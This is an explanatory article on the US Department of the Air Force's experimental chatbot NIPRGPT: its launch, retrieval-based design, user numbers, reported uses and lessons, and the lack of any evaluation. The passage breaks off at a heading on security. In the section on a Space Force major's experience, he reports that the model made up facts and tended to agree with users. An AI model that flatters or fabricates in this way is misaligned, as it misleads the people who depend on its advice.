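# NIPRGPT: the US Department of the Air Force's experimental generative AI chatbot, 2024–2025

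## What was NIPRGPT, and why did the Air Force build its own chatbot?

NIPRGPT was an experimental chatbot that the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) opened to its staff on 10 June 2024 and scheduled to close on 31 December 2025. Users typed questions or instructions and got written replies, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department presented it as a trial to learn what its workforce wanted from such software before buying any on a large scale.

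The DAF includes the Air Force, whose members are called Airmen, and the Space Force, whose members are called Guardians. Its research organisation, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), developed and ran the chatbot. "NIPR" comes from NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, which the US military uses for unclassified work. Users logged in with a Common Access Card (CAC), the identity card that gives military staff and contractors access to defence systems.

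A chatbot like NIPRGPT depends on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, described the technology as producing content with an "apparent coherence" that once required a human author. The word "apparent" fits because an LLM can write a fluent sentence that is false.

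### Before the launch

Soon after ChatGPT became popular in early 2023, defence officials up to Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall suggested uses for it, from purchasing to mission planning. Hicks's memo of 10 August 2023 set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI across the Pentagon. By November, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Launches New NIPRGPT Generative AI Tool*, Hicks had counted more than 180 cases where such tools could help "with oversight", including debugging software and summarising text.

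Most staff still could not use the tools. On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, barred Guardians from putting government data into web-based generative AI tools, and from using the tools on government systems without specific approval. KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a Reuters report, quotes "data aggregation risks" as the reason. Costa did not explain the phrase, but the usual worry is that harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. Costa also cited cybersecurity and procurement rules.

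The ban was temporary and covered only the Space Force. A spokesperson called it a "strategic pause". In the memo, Costa promised further guidance within about a month and wrote that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce". But security restrictions on the Air Force network also blocked public models such as ChatGPT, according to a 2025 Defense Acquisition Magazine article on Space Force purchasing.

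Most of the public evidence that staff wanted these tools before NIPRGPT comes from Nicolas Chaillan, who was selling one. Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, had left in 2021 and founded Ask Sage, a platform that gives government users access to several companies' models. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), that Ask Sage had 6,500 users in the Air Force, and that some defence staff paid the $30 monthly fee themselves because the platform made writing reports easier. He also said the Space Force pause had affected at least 500 Guardians. A Pentagon spokesperson could not verify the user numbers when asked by Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*).

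Chaillan also argued that a ban makes data less safe, because staff who cannot use a tool at work will open a personal account on a personal device. He had a commercial interest in that argument, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, from December 2025, gives much the same reason for the department's decision: leaders wanted troops to have an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into unauthorised ones. AFRL officials instead emphasised workload, describing staff under "tremendous stress and toil loads" at a conference in November 2024, according to MeriTalk.

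Commercial products existed by then, but they lacked clearance to handle military data. In July 2023, for example, a Pentagon spokesperson said that defence organisations could temporarily authorise one of them, Ask Sage, for unclassified information that was fit for public release. The company was still seeking permission to handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which law or policy requires the government to protect. Much ordinary military paperwork is CUI, so a tool without that permission is of limited use in an office.

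In December 2023, before NIPRGPT launched, the department's chief information officer, Venice Goodwine, issued a policy that allowed staff to test generative AI inside the Air Force's own Office 365 environment (Myatt, 2024). Elsewhere in the Pentagon, the Army began trying Ask Sage in early 2024, and some organisations had limited use of GPT-4 through Microsoft. The Navy had launched a support chatbot called Amelia in 2023, though it did not run on an LLM.

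After Costa's memo, Chaillan wondered whether the Pentagon was "thinking of building their own stuff" and predicted that this would cost taxpayers a great deal. No Pentagon official had publicly discussed such a plan at that point. The DAF launched NIPRGPT a little over eight months later.

### The launch and its stated purposes

The department announced the chatbot in a statement, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024), and at a Pentagon press briefing the same day. Airmen, Guardians, civilian employees and contractors with a CAC could register, and the service was free for them and their units. The statement listed correspondence, background papers and code as tasks for the chatbot. Registration did not guarantee access. Shaw wrote in *NIPRGPT*, an article for Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, that places were limited and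 latecomers might join a waiting list.

Two offices shared the initiative. Goodwine, as the department's chief information officer, led it in partnership with AFRL, which did the technical work. At the laboratory, Alexis Bonnell was chief information officer and director of digital capabilities, and became the project's main public voice. Collen Roller, a senior computer scientist there, explained its technical origins at the briefing, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* later identified Roller as its creator. Chandra Donelson, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, spoke about policy and purchasing. (Donelson's office is separate from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which ran Task Force Lima.)

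NIPRGPT grew out of Dark Saber, a software platform at AFRL's Information Directorate in Rome, New York. The department described it as an "ecosystem" of Airmen and Guardians, meaning a community of service members with the tools to write and deploy software quickly. Roller said at the briefing that the laboratory's team had spent recent years studying how the Air Force and Space Force might use the technology for both tactical operations and administrative tasks.

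Officials gave several reasons for running the experiment, the simplest being practice. "Technology is learned by doing," Donelson said in the statement, and Goodwine wanted staff to develop skills alongside the department's other modernisation work. Bonnell warned that the change would not be "instant perfection", because people have to learn how to ask a model questions that get useful answers. The department also promised training, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Enables 'Responsible' Experimenting With Generative AI*.

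Air Force Times' *Air Force, Space Force unveil tool for AI experimentation* reported that the services also hoped to gauge whether their people wanted the capability at all. Usage was a rough measure of demand because NIPRGPT was free and the network blocked the best-known alternatives. Heavy use would show that staff wanted some such tool, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the department should pay for one or whether staff would have chosen NIPRGPT over a commercial rival.

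On the technical side, AFRL listed computational efficiency, resource utilisation and security compliance as the "key metrics". These mean, roughly, how much computing the chatbot needed for the work it did, how fully it used the available hardware, and whether it met the military's security rules. The first two would directly affect the cost of running a service for the whole department. AFRL gave no targets for any of the three in its launch statement, so it is hard for an outsider to say what a good result would have been.

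The last purpose was to inform policy and purchasing. "We are not committing to any single model or technology or vendor," Donelson told reporters, adding that it was too early. Bonnell expected companies to test their models on the platform, and some models to be "great at some use cases and not so great at others". Records of real use would help the department decide what to buy. In July 2024 Bonnell said the department would have "evidence-based insight at the negotiating table" (Albon, 2024, *Air Force's ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months*).

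Officials called NIPRGPT an "experimental bridge". Bonnell said that the larger commercial tools were still "navigating our intense security parameters and other processes", and NIPRGPT would give staff something to use and learn on until those tools arrived. In its launch statement, the department wrote that it would keep exploring "maturing industry solutions" while NIPRGPT ran, which suggests that it expected commercial products to take over at some point. DefenseScoop later described NIPRGPT as a bridge "between the services", but the launch statement does not support that reading. A listing on Tradewinds, a Pentagon website for AI products, called NIPRGPT a prototype, put the word "tool" in quotation marks and described it as "an experiment only".

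Aaron Walker, an analyst at the research firm IDC, questioned whether the Air Force should move so early, telling a reporter that "learning by doing is well and good until sensitive information is exposed", in an article carried by Nordot. He approved of starting on an unclassified network, but noted that people mislabel information and suggested that defence agencies might benefit from letting civilian ones "work out some of the kinks". Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, later took a more favourable view. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, that using NIPRGPT was "like training on a simulator that actually has some live data".

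### How it answered questions from a unit's own documents

An LLM on its own can draw only on its training text, which is unlikely to include a particular squadron's rules. NIPRGPT addressed this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages in supplied documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) lists RAG as the platform's main feature.

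Here is an invented example. A squadron office uploads its twelve-page leave policy to a workspace in the chatbot, and a sergeant asks who has to approve twenty days of leave. In a typical RAG system, the following happens:

1. The software extracts the text of the policy and cuts it into short passages, perhaps a paragraph each.

2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists, and stores the lists in an index.

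3. When the question comes in, the software converts that into numbers too and looks for the closest passages. It finds a paragraph requiring the squadron commander's signature on any request longer than fourteen days.

4. It places that paragraph in front of the model together with the question and an instruction to answer from the supplied text.

5. The model replies that the squadron commander has to approve the request, ideally with a pointer to the paragraph.

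Without the retrieval step, the model would have to rely on what it had learned about military leave in general, and it might well give a wrong answer. If the office replaces the policy, the model can use the new rule immediately without being retrained, because the passage is added to the question, not to the model.

The method reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The search can pick the wrong paragraph or an outdated version of the policy, and the model can misinterpret the right paragraph. The department told users in the FAQ that generative AI is an assistive tool and "not authoritative", and that they were responsible for checking the output.

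Bonnell saw RAG as a way to avoid slow IT projects. Staff who wanted a tool for their own job could load the documents they already worked with, and would no longer "have to wait for a dashboard to be developed". The department treats the details of NIPRGPT's architecture as controlled information, so it is not publicly known how closely the system followed the five steps above.

### Which models ran underneath

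Accounts of what NIPRGPT ran on differ slightly. Nordot reported that AFRL was experimenting with self-hosted open-source LLMs at the launch. Anyone can download an open-source model, and an organisation that self-hosts one runs it on computing it controls, so questions do not go to the model's maker. The laboratory was not training the model, and it did not use what people typed to refine the responses. Air Force Times reported that AFRL had built the chatbot with publicly available models as a baseline and would work with companies to test and integrate their products.

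Eighteen months later, in December 2025, a DAF spokesperson described NIPRGPT differently, telling DefenseScoop that it was a set of commercial tools "integrated by industry in coordination with AFRL". Yet an article published weeks earlier in Defense Acquisition Magazine called the platform "developed by the government" and counted access to its source code as an advantage. Also in December, Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that NIPRGPT used customised versions of publicly available models, which "reportedly included" Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The magazine did not give a source for those reports. Gemini and Claude are proprietary models that people can pay to use but cannot download, so they do not fit the description given at the launch.

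The set of models probably changed. AFRL said from the start that it would bring in vendors' tools, so an experiment that began with open models could have added commercial ones later. "Publicly available" could also describe either a model that anyone can download or a product that anyone can subscribe to. Both explanations are inferences. The spokesperson's wording also calls for some caution, because "commercial tools integrated by industry" is a convenient reply to AI companies' complaints that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when it could use commercial products.

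The accounts do agree that the Air Force did not create its own language model. NIPRGPT was an application built around models that others had trained, and it provided a secure login, workspaces for documents and the retrieval system. It is less clear how much of the application AFRL's staff wrote and how much contractors wrote. DefenseScoop reported that the platform was to close at the end of "the current contract", but did not name the contractor.

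The department never publicly disclosed which models it used. In the FAQ, which it cleared for release in July 2025, it said that a certified Defense Department red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had tested the deployed LLMs, and that NIPRGPT had never loaded or accessed "nation state actor" models. It did not define that term or name any model or version. The department's *NIPRGPT Resources* page offered little more, with "coming soon" in place of videos and articles. Users' experiences are therefore harder to interpret, because someone who found the chatbot poor at a task in 2024 and someone who found it good in 2025 may have been using different models.

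## How many people used NIPRGPT, and for what?

The Department of the Air Force appears to have published only two totals for NIPRGPT's users. In September 2024, three months after the launch, AFRL said more than 80,000 Airmen and Guardians had experimented with the chatbot, according to Military Times. In December 2025, weeks before its closure, a department spokesperson told DefenseScoop that more than 700,000 people across the Defense Department had used it during its development and pilot phase.

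Both totals count people who ever used NIPRGPT, so someone who tried it once in June 2024 would count the same as a programmer who used it every day. The total can't fall, even if most users lose interest. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the 80,000 as people who "had tried it", which is about as much as can be concluded from the number. It is unclear whether a "user" was someone who had registered or someone who had typed a question.

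The two totals also cover different groups. AFRL counted 80,000 Airmen and Guardians, and did not say whether that included the civilians and contractors who could also register. The 700,000 included people from the other services. Collen Roller, NIPRGPT's creator, said at an NVIDIA event in 2024 that his team had expected only AFRL's own staff to use it, and had thought many people would bypass government systems and use ChatGPT. The laboratory later let in other parts of the Defense Department because of the unexpected demand, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*. Use within the Air Force and Space Force therefore probably grew by less than the almost ninefold difference between the totals. The early figure may also understate interest, because places were limited at first.

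If 700,000 people used NIPRGPT at least once, that would be about one in five of the department's workforce, which the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, puts at 3.5 million. Roller described his own team at the laboratory as "literally three guys". The team built about a dozen web applications with help from larger Air Force software groups.

Little evidence shows how the total grew between those dates. In January 2025 Aerospace America cited about 80,000 users, a figure it took from the trade publication Inside Defense and described as four months' growth. This is probably AFRL's September number rather than a new count. NIPRGPT gained an average of about 27,000 users a month in its first three months and about 41,000 a month over the next fifteen, but growth may have come in bursts as new organisations got access. The Army blocked the chatbot on its networks in April 2025,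 which would have cut off one large source of new users.

Neither AFRL nor the Department of the Air Force seems to have released daily or monthly user counts, the number of questions people asked, or the share of users who came back. They could probably have calculated these, since the department told users in its FAQ that it logged and audited all interactions.

A remark by Michael in June 2026 hints that regular use was much lower than 700,000, but it is too vague to provide an estimate. He said that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025, the month GenAI.mil launched (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). He did not define "users". If he meant people who regularly used any approved tool, then at most about one in nine of the people who had tried NIPRGPT still used it regularly. But the Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, had 75,000 users by August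 2025 (Comanse, *Army Intelligence*, 2025), which would leave almost nobody for NIPRGPT if both figures use the same definition. Michael was also describing how fast GenAI.mil had grown, and a low starting point makes that growth look better.

### Summarising, drafting and code

At a conference in November 2024, AFRL's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, said the chatbot's three main uses were summarising documents, drafting documents and getting help with code, according to DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. She did not say what share of use each accounted for or how AFRL had ranked them. The department's list of suggested tasks at launch included drafting and code but not summarising, so users were partly doing what officials had told them the tool was for.

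Bullock added that pilots and other personnel were getting help with code, as well as computer scientists and engineers. A person can describe a small program to an LLM in ordinary English and get a first version back. A pilot who keeps a squadron's training records in a spreadsheet, for instance, could ask for a script that highlights everyone whose next check is due within thirty days. Roller said similarly in February 2025 that generative AI lets "a non technical expert" build simple applications very quickly. Neither described a program that a pilot had written, or said whether it worked. People who can't program also find it hard to notice when a script runs without errors but gives the wrong answer.

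In January 2025 Alexis Bonnell, AFRL's chief information officer, told an aerospace conference in Orlando that coders and developers on the platform reported productivity gains of 25 to 85 percent, according to Aerospace America. The meaning of that range depends on what the coders were estimating. If they produced 25 to 85 percent more in an hour, a job that used to take 40 hours would now take between 22 and 32. If they saved 25 to 85 percent of their time, the same job would take between 6 and 30 hours. The magazine did not report how many coders had answered or how AFRL had asked them. The figures are also the coders' own impressions, which can differ a good deal from measured gains.

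Accounts by named users are rare, and most are brief. At Vandenberg Space Force Base, 2nd Lt. Gabriel Losey, a project engineer with training in software, told Shaw that NIPRGPT was "a great tool to help me stay ahead and to guide my research", referring to changes in programming. The base's public affairs office published the remark without an example. Roller's favourite use was to put all his team's meetings into the chatbot and have it summarise what he had done that day. Roller built the chatbot, so he is not a typical user, but the task is a good example of the routine office work that officials hoped to reduce.

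NIPRGPT also helped to produce one published article, *Tailoring Generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025), which appeared on the website of the Air Force's training command and is about AFRL's efforts to teach staff to use generative AI. An editor's note at the end discloses the chatbot's assistance but does not specify whether it wrote a first draft, tidied up a finished one or did something in between.

AFRL aimed its training material mostly at people in desk jobs. By the end of March 2025, Hawkins wrote, the laboratory had put guides with sample prompts on the platform for supervisors and for administrative and human resources staff, and it planned others for purchasing, legal and public affairs staff. The department's rules limited what some of these people could do with the tool. The rules barred users from entering personally identifiable information, for example, so a human resources officer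 could ask for help with a job description but not with a named person's file.

Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, used NIPRGPT's code to build its own chatbot, CENTGPT, for classified networks. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that staff there faced a "crushing weight" of meetings and reports after the Israel-Hamas war began. GovCIO Media & Research reported that generic summaries helped less than the command had hoped. The command had more success with writing code, supporting staff work and flagging documents that it could release, which left people to deal with the doubtful cases. CENTGPT had different users and documents, so this does not contradict Bullock's list, but people may use a chatbot heavily for a task without getting much benefit from it.

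### Bringing their own documents

Bonnell thought the way people used NIPRGPT was more revealing than the number of users. In July 2024, she told reporters that most users were supplying their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to fit the tool to their jobs, rather than just asking questions or looking for files, according to Military Times.

Bonnell contrasted this with how her office used to work. Staff would ask the chief information officer for information, and the office would put together something that "very rarely" helped everyone, she said at the November conference, according to MeriTalk. With NIPRGPT, she saw people build what she called a "knowledge universe" around themselves. This seems to mean a workspace holding the regulations, reports and notes that one person's job depends on, which that person can add to without asking the IT department. Documents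 in a workspace stayed private unless the user shared them.

This roughly fits Bullock's three uses, because someone who uploads a long regulation and asks for a summary is both summarising and using their own documents. But Bonnell described the scale only as "most users", and she did so within two months of the launch. Early users of an experimental tool are likely to be keener on technology than their colleagues and more willing to spend time loading files into it. AFRL does not appear to have said whether the pattern held once hundreds of thousands of others had joined.

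### A strategic plan turned into tickets

The most detailed account by a user comes from Maj. Caleb "CJ" Werner of Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its satellites and other equipment. Werner admits in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that he did little with NIPRGPT at first. He had a heavy workload and no guidance, and exploring AI seemed "an unaffordable luxury".

That changed in a quiet spell after Thanksgiving, which must have been in 2024 given the dates of the launch and the article. Werner's team was setting up a new programme and had to convert its strategic plan into tickets in Jira, a planning tool where each ticket describes one piece of work. The team needed so many tickets that Werner turned to the chatbot in what he calls "near desperation".

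He gave NIPRGPT the plan and asked for tickets with a description, a definition of when the work would count as finished, and criteria for accepting it. The goals also had to be specific, measurable, actionable, relevant and time-bound. In an invented example, if a plan includes the aim to "strengthen ties with industry", a ticket might require one officer to meet at least five suppliers by 31 March and circulate their comments within a week. If the user does not provide the number of suppliers and the deadlines, the model will make up plausible ones, and somebody on the team has to decide whether they make sense.

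Over the next two weeks, Werner also had NIPRGPT write code to automate various tasks, including creating tickets. He reports in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that one person now did in one or two hours work that had taken two or three people a full week.

Two or three people working a 40-hour week provide 80 to 120 person-hours. Doing the same work in one or two hours saves 78 to 119 person-hours, or roughly 98 to 99 percent, far above the 25 to 85 percent that Bonnell attributed to coders.

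The "before" figure may be too high. Werner does not say that anyone recorded their hours, and a job that occupies three people for a week rarely fills all their working time, because they also answer email, attend meetings and wait for each other. If each of them spent a quarter of the week on it, the job took 20 to 30 person-hours. The work would then have gone 10 to 30 times faster, which is still a large saving.

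The "after" figure may be too low, because it isn't clear that it includes time spent fixing the chatbot's mistakes. NIPRGPT's code often did not match what Jira's import function required, and Werner's team had to correct it by hand in simple tools such as WordPad. Werner writes in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that these corrections sometimes took long enough to cancel out the time saved, especially when the team wanted perfect code. One person would have to spend almost two weeks debugging to cancel out a saving of 78 hours. So either the cancelled savings were on much smaller jobs, or the one or two hours cover only the time spent with the chatbot. If a job also needed three eight-hour days of debugging, it would take 25 or 26 hours in total, and the work would go three to five times faster.

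There is also no comparison group. Werner describes one team's work on tasks that it chose because they looked suitable, and no similar team did the same planning without NIPRGPT. He says that the quality of the plans improved "dramatically" and that the goals became clearer and more cohesive, but he doesn't mention anyone scoring them or checking later whether the team met them. Chatbots are good at writing goals that sound clear. The magazine also asks defence staff to send in lessons from their own projects and tells them that many of its authors get "promoted or rewarded", which probably attracts more success stories than failures. (It prints the views as the authors' own, not as official policy.)

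Even so, a large time saving is easy to believe. Turning a long document into many short entries with the same format is tedious for people and well suited to an LLM, and Werner had little reason to mention the debugging if he only wanted to impress. His account is good evidence that NIPRGPT could quickly produce a first draft of a plan, but weak evidence of how long the whole job took and almost no evidence of how much time an average user saved.

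Werner is more cautious about getting other people to use the tool. It took time to learn, and his team started with simple jobs, such as polishing text and generating ideas, using the chatbot more to review than to write. The hardest part at first was knowing where to begin. The team got past this by asking NIPRGPT how it could help, which Werner found surprisingly effective, and they learned the basics of writing prompts from free online courses. He also warns that the model makes up facts and tends to agree with the user, which is a problem in planning, where a team may want to hear about flaws in its strategy. He concluded that staff would need training before the wider workforce adopted AI.

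Werner thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of awareness and access, rather than scepticism. Many of his colleagues, in a command responsible for buying new technology, did not know that NIPRGPT existed or how to get into it, even months after AFRL had announced that it had 80,000 users. By the time Werner wrote the article, the Space Force had more AI tools and was running campaigns to tell staff about them.

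## What did the Air Force learn from its users?

AFRL learned about NIPRGPT's users mainly by logging what they did, reading the comments they sent from inside the tool, and meeting some of them. Officials have described several lessons, mostly in interviews and at conferences, but have published almost none of the data apart from user totals.

### How feedback reached the laboratory

The logs covered the most people because they recorded every interaction, including those of users who would never send feedback. The Department of the Air Force required everyone to accept government monitoring when they logged in, and people who know that their employer can read their questions may avoid asking some of them. The logs are also a poor guide to whether the chatbot helped anyone. If a logistics officer uploaded a 90-page regulation, asked for a summary and left, the log would show the request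 and the reply, but not whether the officer used the summary or whether it left out an important rule.

Users could explain such problems through a "Feedback & Support" function, which sent a message to the NIPRGPT mailbox. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) also used the chatbot's Tradewinds page to ask for suggestions and promised to work with AFRL on using them, but the page's comment section reads "No Comments". AFRL does not appear to have published how many messages it received or what they were about.

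The Air Force Research Laboratory could learn more about what a unit was trying to do by meeting with it. Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, said in November 2024 that her team met with users who wanted more than NIPRGPT offered. She did not say how many units the team had met or how it chose them.

### Demand was real

In July 2024, AFRL's chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, told reporters that high usage confirmed that Airmen and Guardians wanted generative AI tools, according to Military Times. She cited the number of people who had tried NIPRGPT and the fact that many of them loaded their own documents into it.

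The user totals don't show how many people kept using NIPRGPT, but there is a little evidence of continued use from CENTGPT, Central Command's offshoot. The command's Schuyler Moore said in October 2024 that CENTGPT had more than 500 users. The number online at any one time had grown from single digits to nearly 50, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence*. That is almost one user in ten, which suggests that many had made it part of their work. But Central Command's staff may have needed such a tool more than most, because they were working on a classified network during a regional war.

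Collen Roller, NIPRGPT's creator, went further than Bonnell, claiming that a secure chatbot had stopped staff from using insecure ones. "We don't have people throwing documents or information into ChatGPT anymore," he said in 2024, according to AFCEA. He gave no figures, and the claim is too strong for the Pentagon as a whole. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) reports that after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, Defense Department employees used it on military computers, which stayed connected to Chinese servers for several days. Those employees may not have had access to NIPRGPT, or known about it. NIPRGPT may have reduced the use of outside chatbots, but nobody seems to have published measurements from before and after its launch.

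### Users wanted better features, and some wanted their own copy

Bullock told DefenseScoop in November 2024 that as people grew more excited about NIPRGPT, they asked for "better and better features". Her team would then tell them that they needed a different product, which a small business or another commercial partner already sold. She did not name the features or the companies.

This fits AFRL's view of NIPRGPT as a bridge to commercial tools, which Bullock hoped would "vastly surpass" it. But the advice to buy something else was not easy to follow. NIPRGPT was free for units, and a unit that wanted a commercial product would have to find the money and make sure the product had security approval.

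Some users asked for a separate copy of NIPRGPT for their organisation. Bullock said her team's reaction was "Oh, do we really?" She didn't explain the objection, but it was probably that each copy needs computing power, a security approval and people to maintain it. Roller had described his own team as three people. Every security fix would also have to be applied to each copy.

A separate copy can still make sense where the original isn't available. Central Command put CENTGPT on the military's secret network, which NIPRGPT did not serve. Moore said staff there previously had to search the internet on another computer, remember what they saw and retype it.

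### There was not enough computing power

Bullock also said that "the compute is not there", referring to the hardware needed to run AI models. An LLM does a large amount of calculation for every piece of text it writes, usually on specialised chips. When too many people ask questions at once, the system has to delay its answers or reject some requests. AFRL was not training its own model, so it needed computing power mainly to answer questions, and that need grows with every new user.

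Bullock said that neither the government's high-performance computers nor commercial vendors had the type of computing AFRL needed for the chatbot. She partly blamed Congress, which in her view had not planned for the technology to arrive so quickly. One likely difficulty is that research supercomputers mostly run long jobs from a queue, such as simulating airflow over a wing, while a chatbot has to answer within seconds.

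AFRL responded with what Bullock called a modular architecture and a hybrid approach. A modular system has parts that engineers can move or replace separately, such as the web page, the document search and the language model. A hybrid system runs partly on an organisation's own machines and partly on a vendor's. As a hypothetical example, if the government's machines could handle 500 questions a minute and 700 arrived, the software would send the other 200 to a commercial cloud with the same security approval, and users would notice no difference. Bullock did not say how far AFRL had got with this design, how large the shortfall was or how long users had to wait.

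This lesson has the best support from outside AFRL. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published a month after Bullock spoke, reported that even the most advanced pilots were short of computing resources. It did not list the pilots, so NIPRGPT may have been one of them. Officials on Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme, described a related problem to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports their view that government buyers often underestimate costs because they think about training a model and forget the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

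### Usage data could help in price talks

Bonnell expected the records to help the department negotiate with vendors. She said in July 2024 that following usage trends would give AFRL a sense of which features staff wanted and what the tools might be worth to them. She described the alternative to reporters as "throwing some AI at it".

An organisation can save a lot of money by knowing how many of its staff use a chatbot regularly. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 staff use one every week. Licences for everyone at $20 a month each would cost $200,000 a month, or $200 for each regular user. If the organisation knows who the regular users are, it can buy 1,000 licences for $20,000 a month or ask the vendor to charge by use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, has a chatbot platform for federal agencies called USAi. GSA officials told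 GAO that they were seeking to pay by use because they did not expect most employees to use it extensively.

NIPRGPT's logs could have supported that sort of decision, but they would have been less helpful for judging what a tool was worth, because users never had to choose between NIPRGPT and a paid alternative. Bonnell was also describing a plan, a month after the launch, and she gave no example of a vendor lowering a price. GAO included NIPRGPT among the purchases it examined and did not describe such a negotiation either.

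### The training programme was not a study of job roles

In March 2025 Courtney Klement, who led AFRL's work on digital culture, told an Air Force training conference that generative AI training should differ by job. Klement described a "secure platform" that let AFRL collect data on how people used LLMs and how AI affected their decisions. The text of Hawkins's 1 April article about the talk does not name the platform, but the title on AFRL's page for the accompanying graphic includes the words "NIPRGPT Experiment".

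Klement said the data helped AFRL see where generative AI fitted into people's work and develop training. The laboratory expected to finish its guides for different jobs by the end of April and was starting hands-on workshops. This is the clearest account of AFRL turning what it learned into resources for users.

The article is an announcement and contains no research method, sample size or findings by job role. A reader can't tell whether human resources staff used NIPRGPT differently from supervisors, or whether either group did better work after reading its guide. Data on decisions would be especially hard to get from logs alone, because AFRL would need to know what people decided and have some idea of what they would have decided without the chatbot, perhaps by giving the same problem to two groups. Klement did not say whether AFRL had done anything like this.

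### Did the data shape Pentagon policy?

In December 2025, a department spokesperson confirmed that NIPRGPT would close and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its insights had been "foundational" in shaping requirements, guardrails and governance for both the department and the Pentagon. The spokesperson said its usage data had also informed the Pentagon's overall strategy for adopting generative AI. The spokesperson did not point to a document, purchase or policy to support these claims, and had an obvious reason to present a project that was ending as a success.

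Some public evidence supports the claim. Six months after the launch, CDAO recommended in the Task Force Lima summary that the Pentagon expand NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT faster, so that staff would have an alternative to less secure commercial models. But CDAO's reason was to prevent leaks, a concern that predated NIPRGPT, and it cited no usage data from the chatbot.

Other recommendations in the summary resemble AFRL's lessons. CDAO wanted the Pentagon to acquire more computing power, rely on commercial products and develop its own only where those did not meet military needs. But the task force studied generative AI across the whole Pentagon, so it could have reached these conclusions without NIPRGPT.

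The evidence that NIPRGPT influenced guardrails is weaker. In December 2024 CDAO released a toolkit to help project leaders assess the risks of generative AI. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit's structure and much of its content came from a responsible AI toolkit that the office had released in November 2023, seven months before NIPRGPT opened. CDAO added 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. Experience with NIPRGPT could have influenced some of them, but CDAO did not mention the chatbot in its announcement.

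The Defense Department also had no formal system for passing such lessons on. GAO found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, and that its policies as of September 2025 did not require officials to do so. Staff at AFRL and CDAO probably still shared what they knew informally, since CDAO had promised to work with the laboratory on feedback. NIPRGPT therefore probably had some influence on Pentagon policy, but outsiders have little reason to accept the stronger description "foundational" until the department shows which requirement or rule came from NIPRGPT's data.

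### The missing evaluation

There appears to be no published evaluation of how well NIPRGPT worked, whether from AFRL, the research organisation RAND, the Pentagon's inspector general or a student at a military college. GAO came closest when it reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including NIPRGPT. But GAO was studying how agencies buy AI, so it examined contracts and interviewed officials and did not test the chatbot's answers or survey its users. It reported that the Air Force had bought support for its chatbot as a service and got expert help through an agreement with the non-profit Wright Brothers Institute. GAO used two other acquisitions to illustrate useful lessons: USAi and Maven, a system that analyses satellite and aerial imagery. Stiles and Netessine wrote in August 2025 that the Defense Department still needed a framework for independently assessing its generative AI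 tools.

GSA showed that a modest evaluation was possible when it studied its own staff chatbot, GSA chat, in 2025. It used logs from the first five weeks, an online survey open to all employees and six follow-up interviews. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* reports that 3,959 people, about 35 percent of staff, used the chatbot in those five weeks, but half of them entered six prompts or fewer. Only 16 percent of users gave feedback on its answers. The survey drew 281 responses from a workforce of about 11,500, and frequent users were more likely to reply. A third of respondents chose inaccurate content as a barrier to using the chatbot more, and a third chose poor output quality. The most common drawback, selected by 52 percent, was that the chatbot did not connect with their existing work software.

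The answers also varied with how often people used the chatbot. GSA's daily and weekly users most often said that it lacked features, much as the enthusiasts who met Bullock's team did. Staff who had only tried it outnumbered these regular users by more than two to one, and they complained mainly about wrong or poor answers. If NIPRGPT's users were similar, AFRL would have learned from its meetings what the keenest users wanted next, but not why others had given up. GSA recommended putting occasional users' needs first when developing new features, and asking people who never used such tools what would change their minds.

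## Why did the Army block NIPRGPT, and why was it shut down?

The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks in April 2025 because officials were concerned about the chatbot's security and handling of sensitive data. The Department of the Air Force shut it down eight months later, citing the Pentagon's launch of GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform for the whole military, and the approaching end of NIPRGPT's contract. No official appears to have publicly linked the two decisions.

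### The Air Force's case that NIPRGPT was secure

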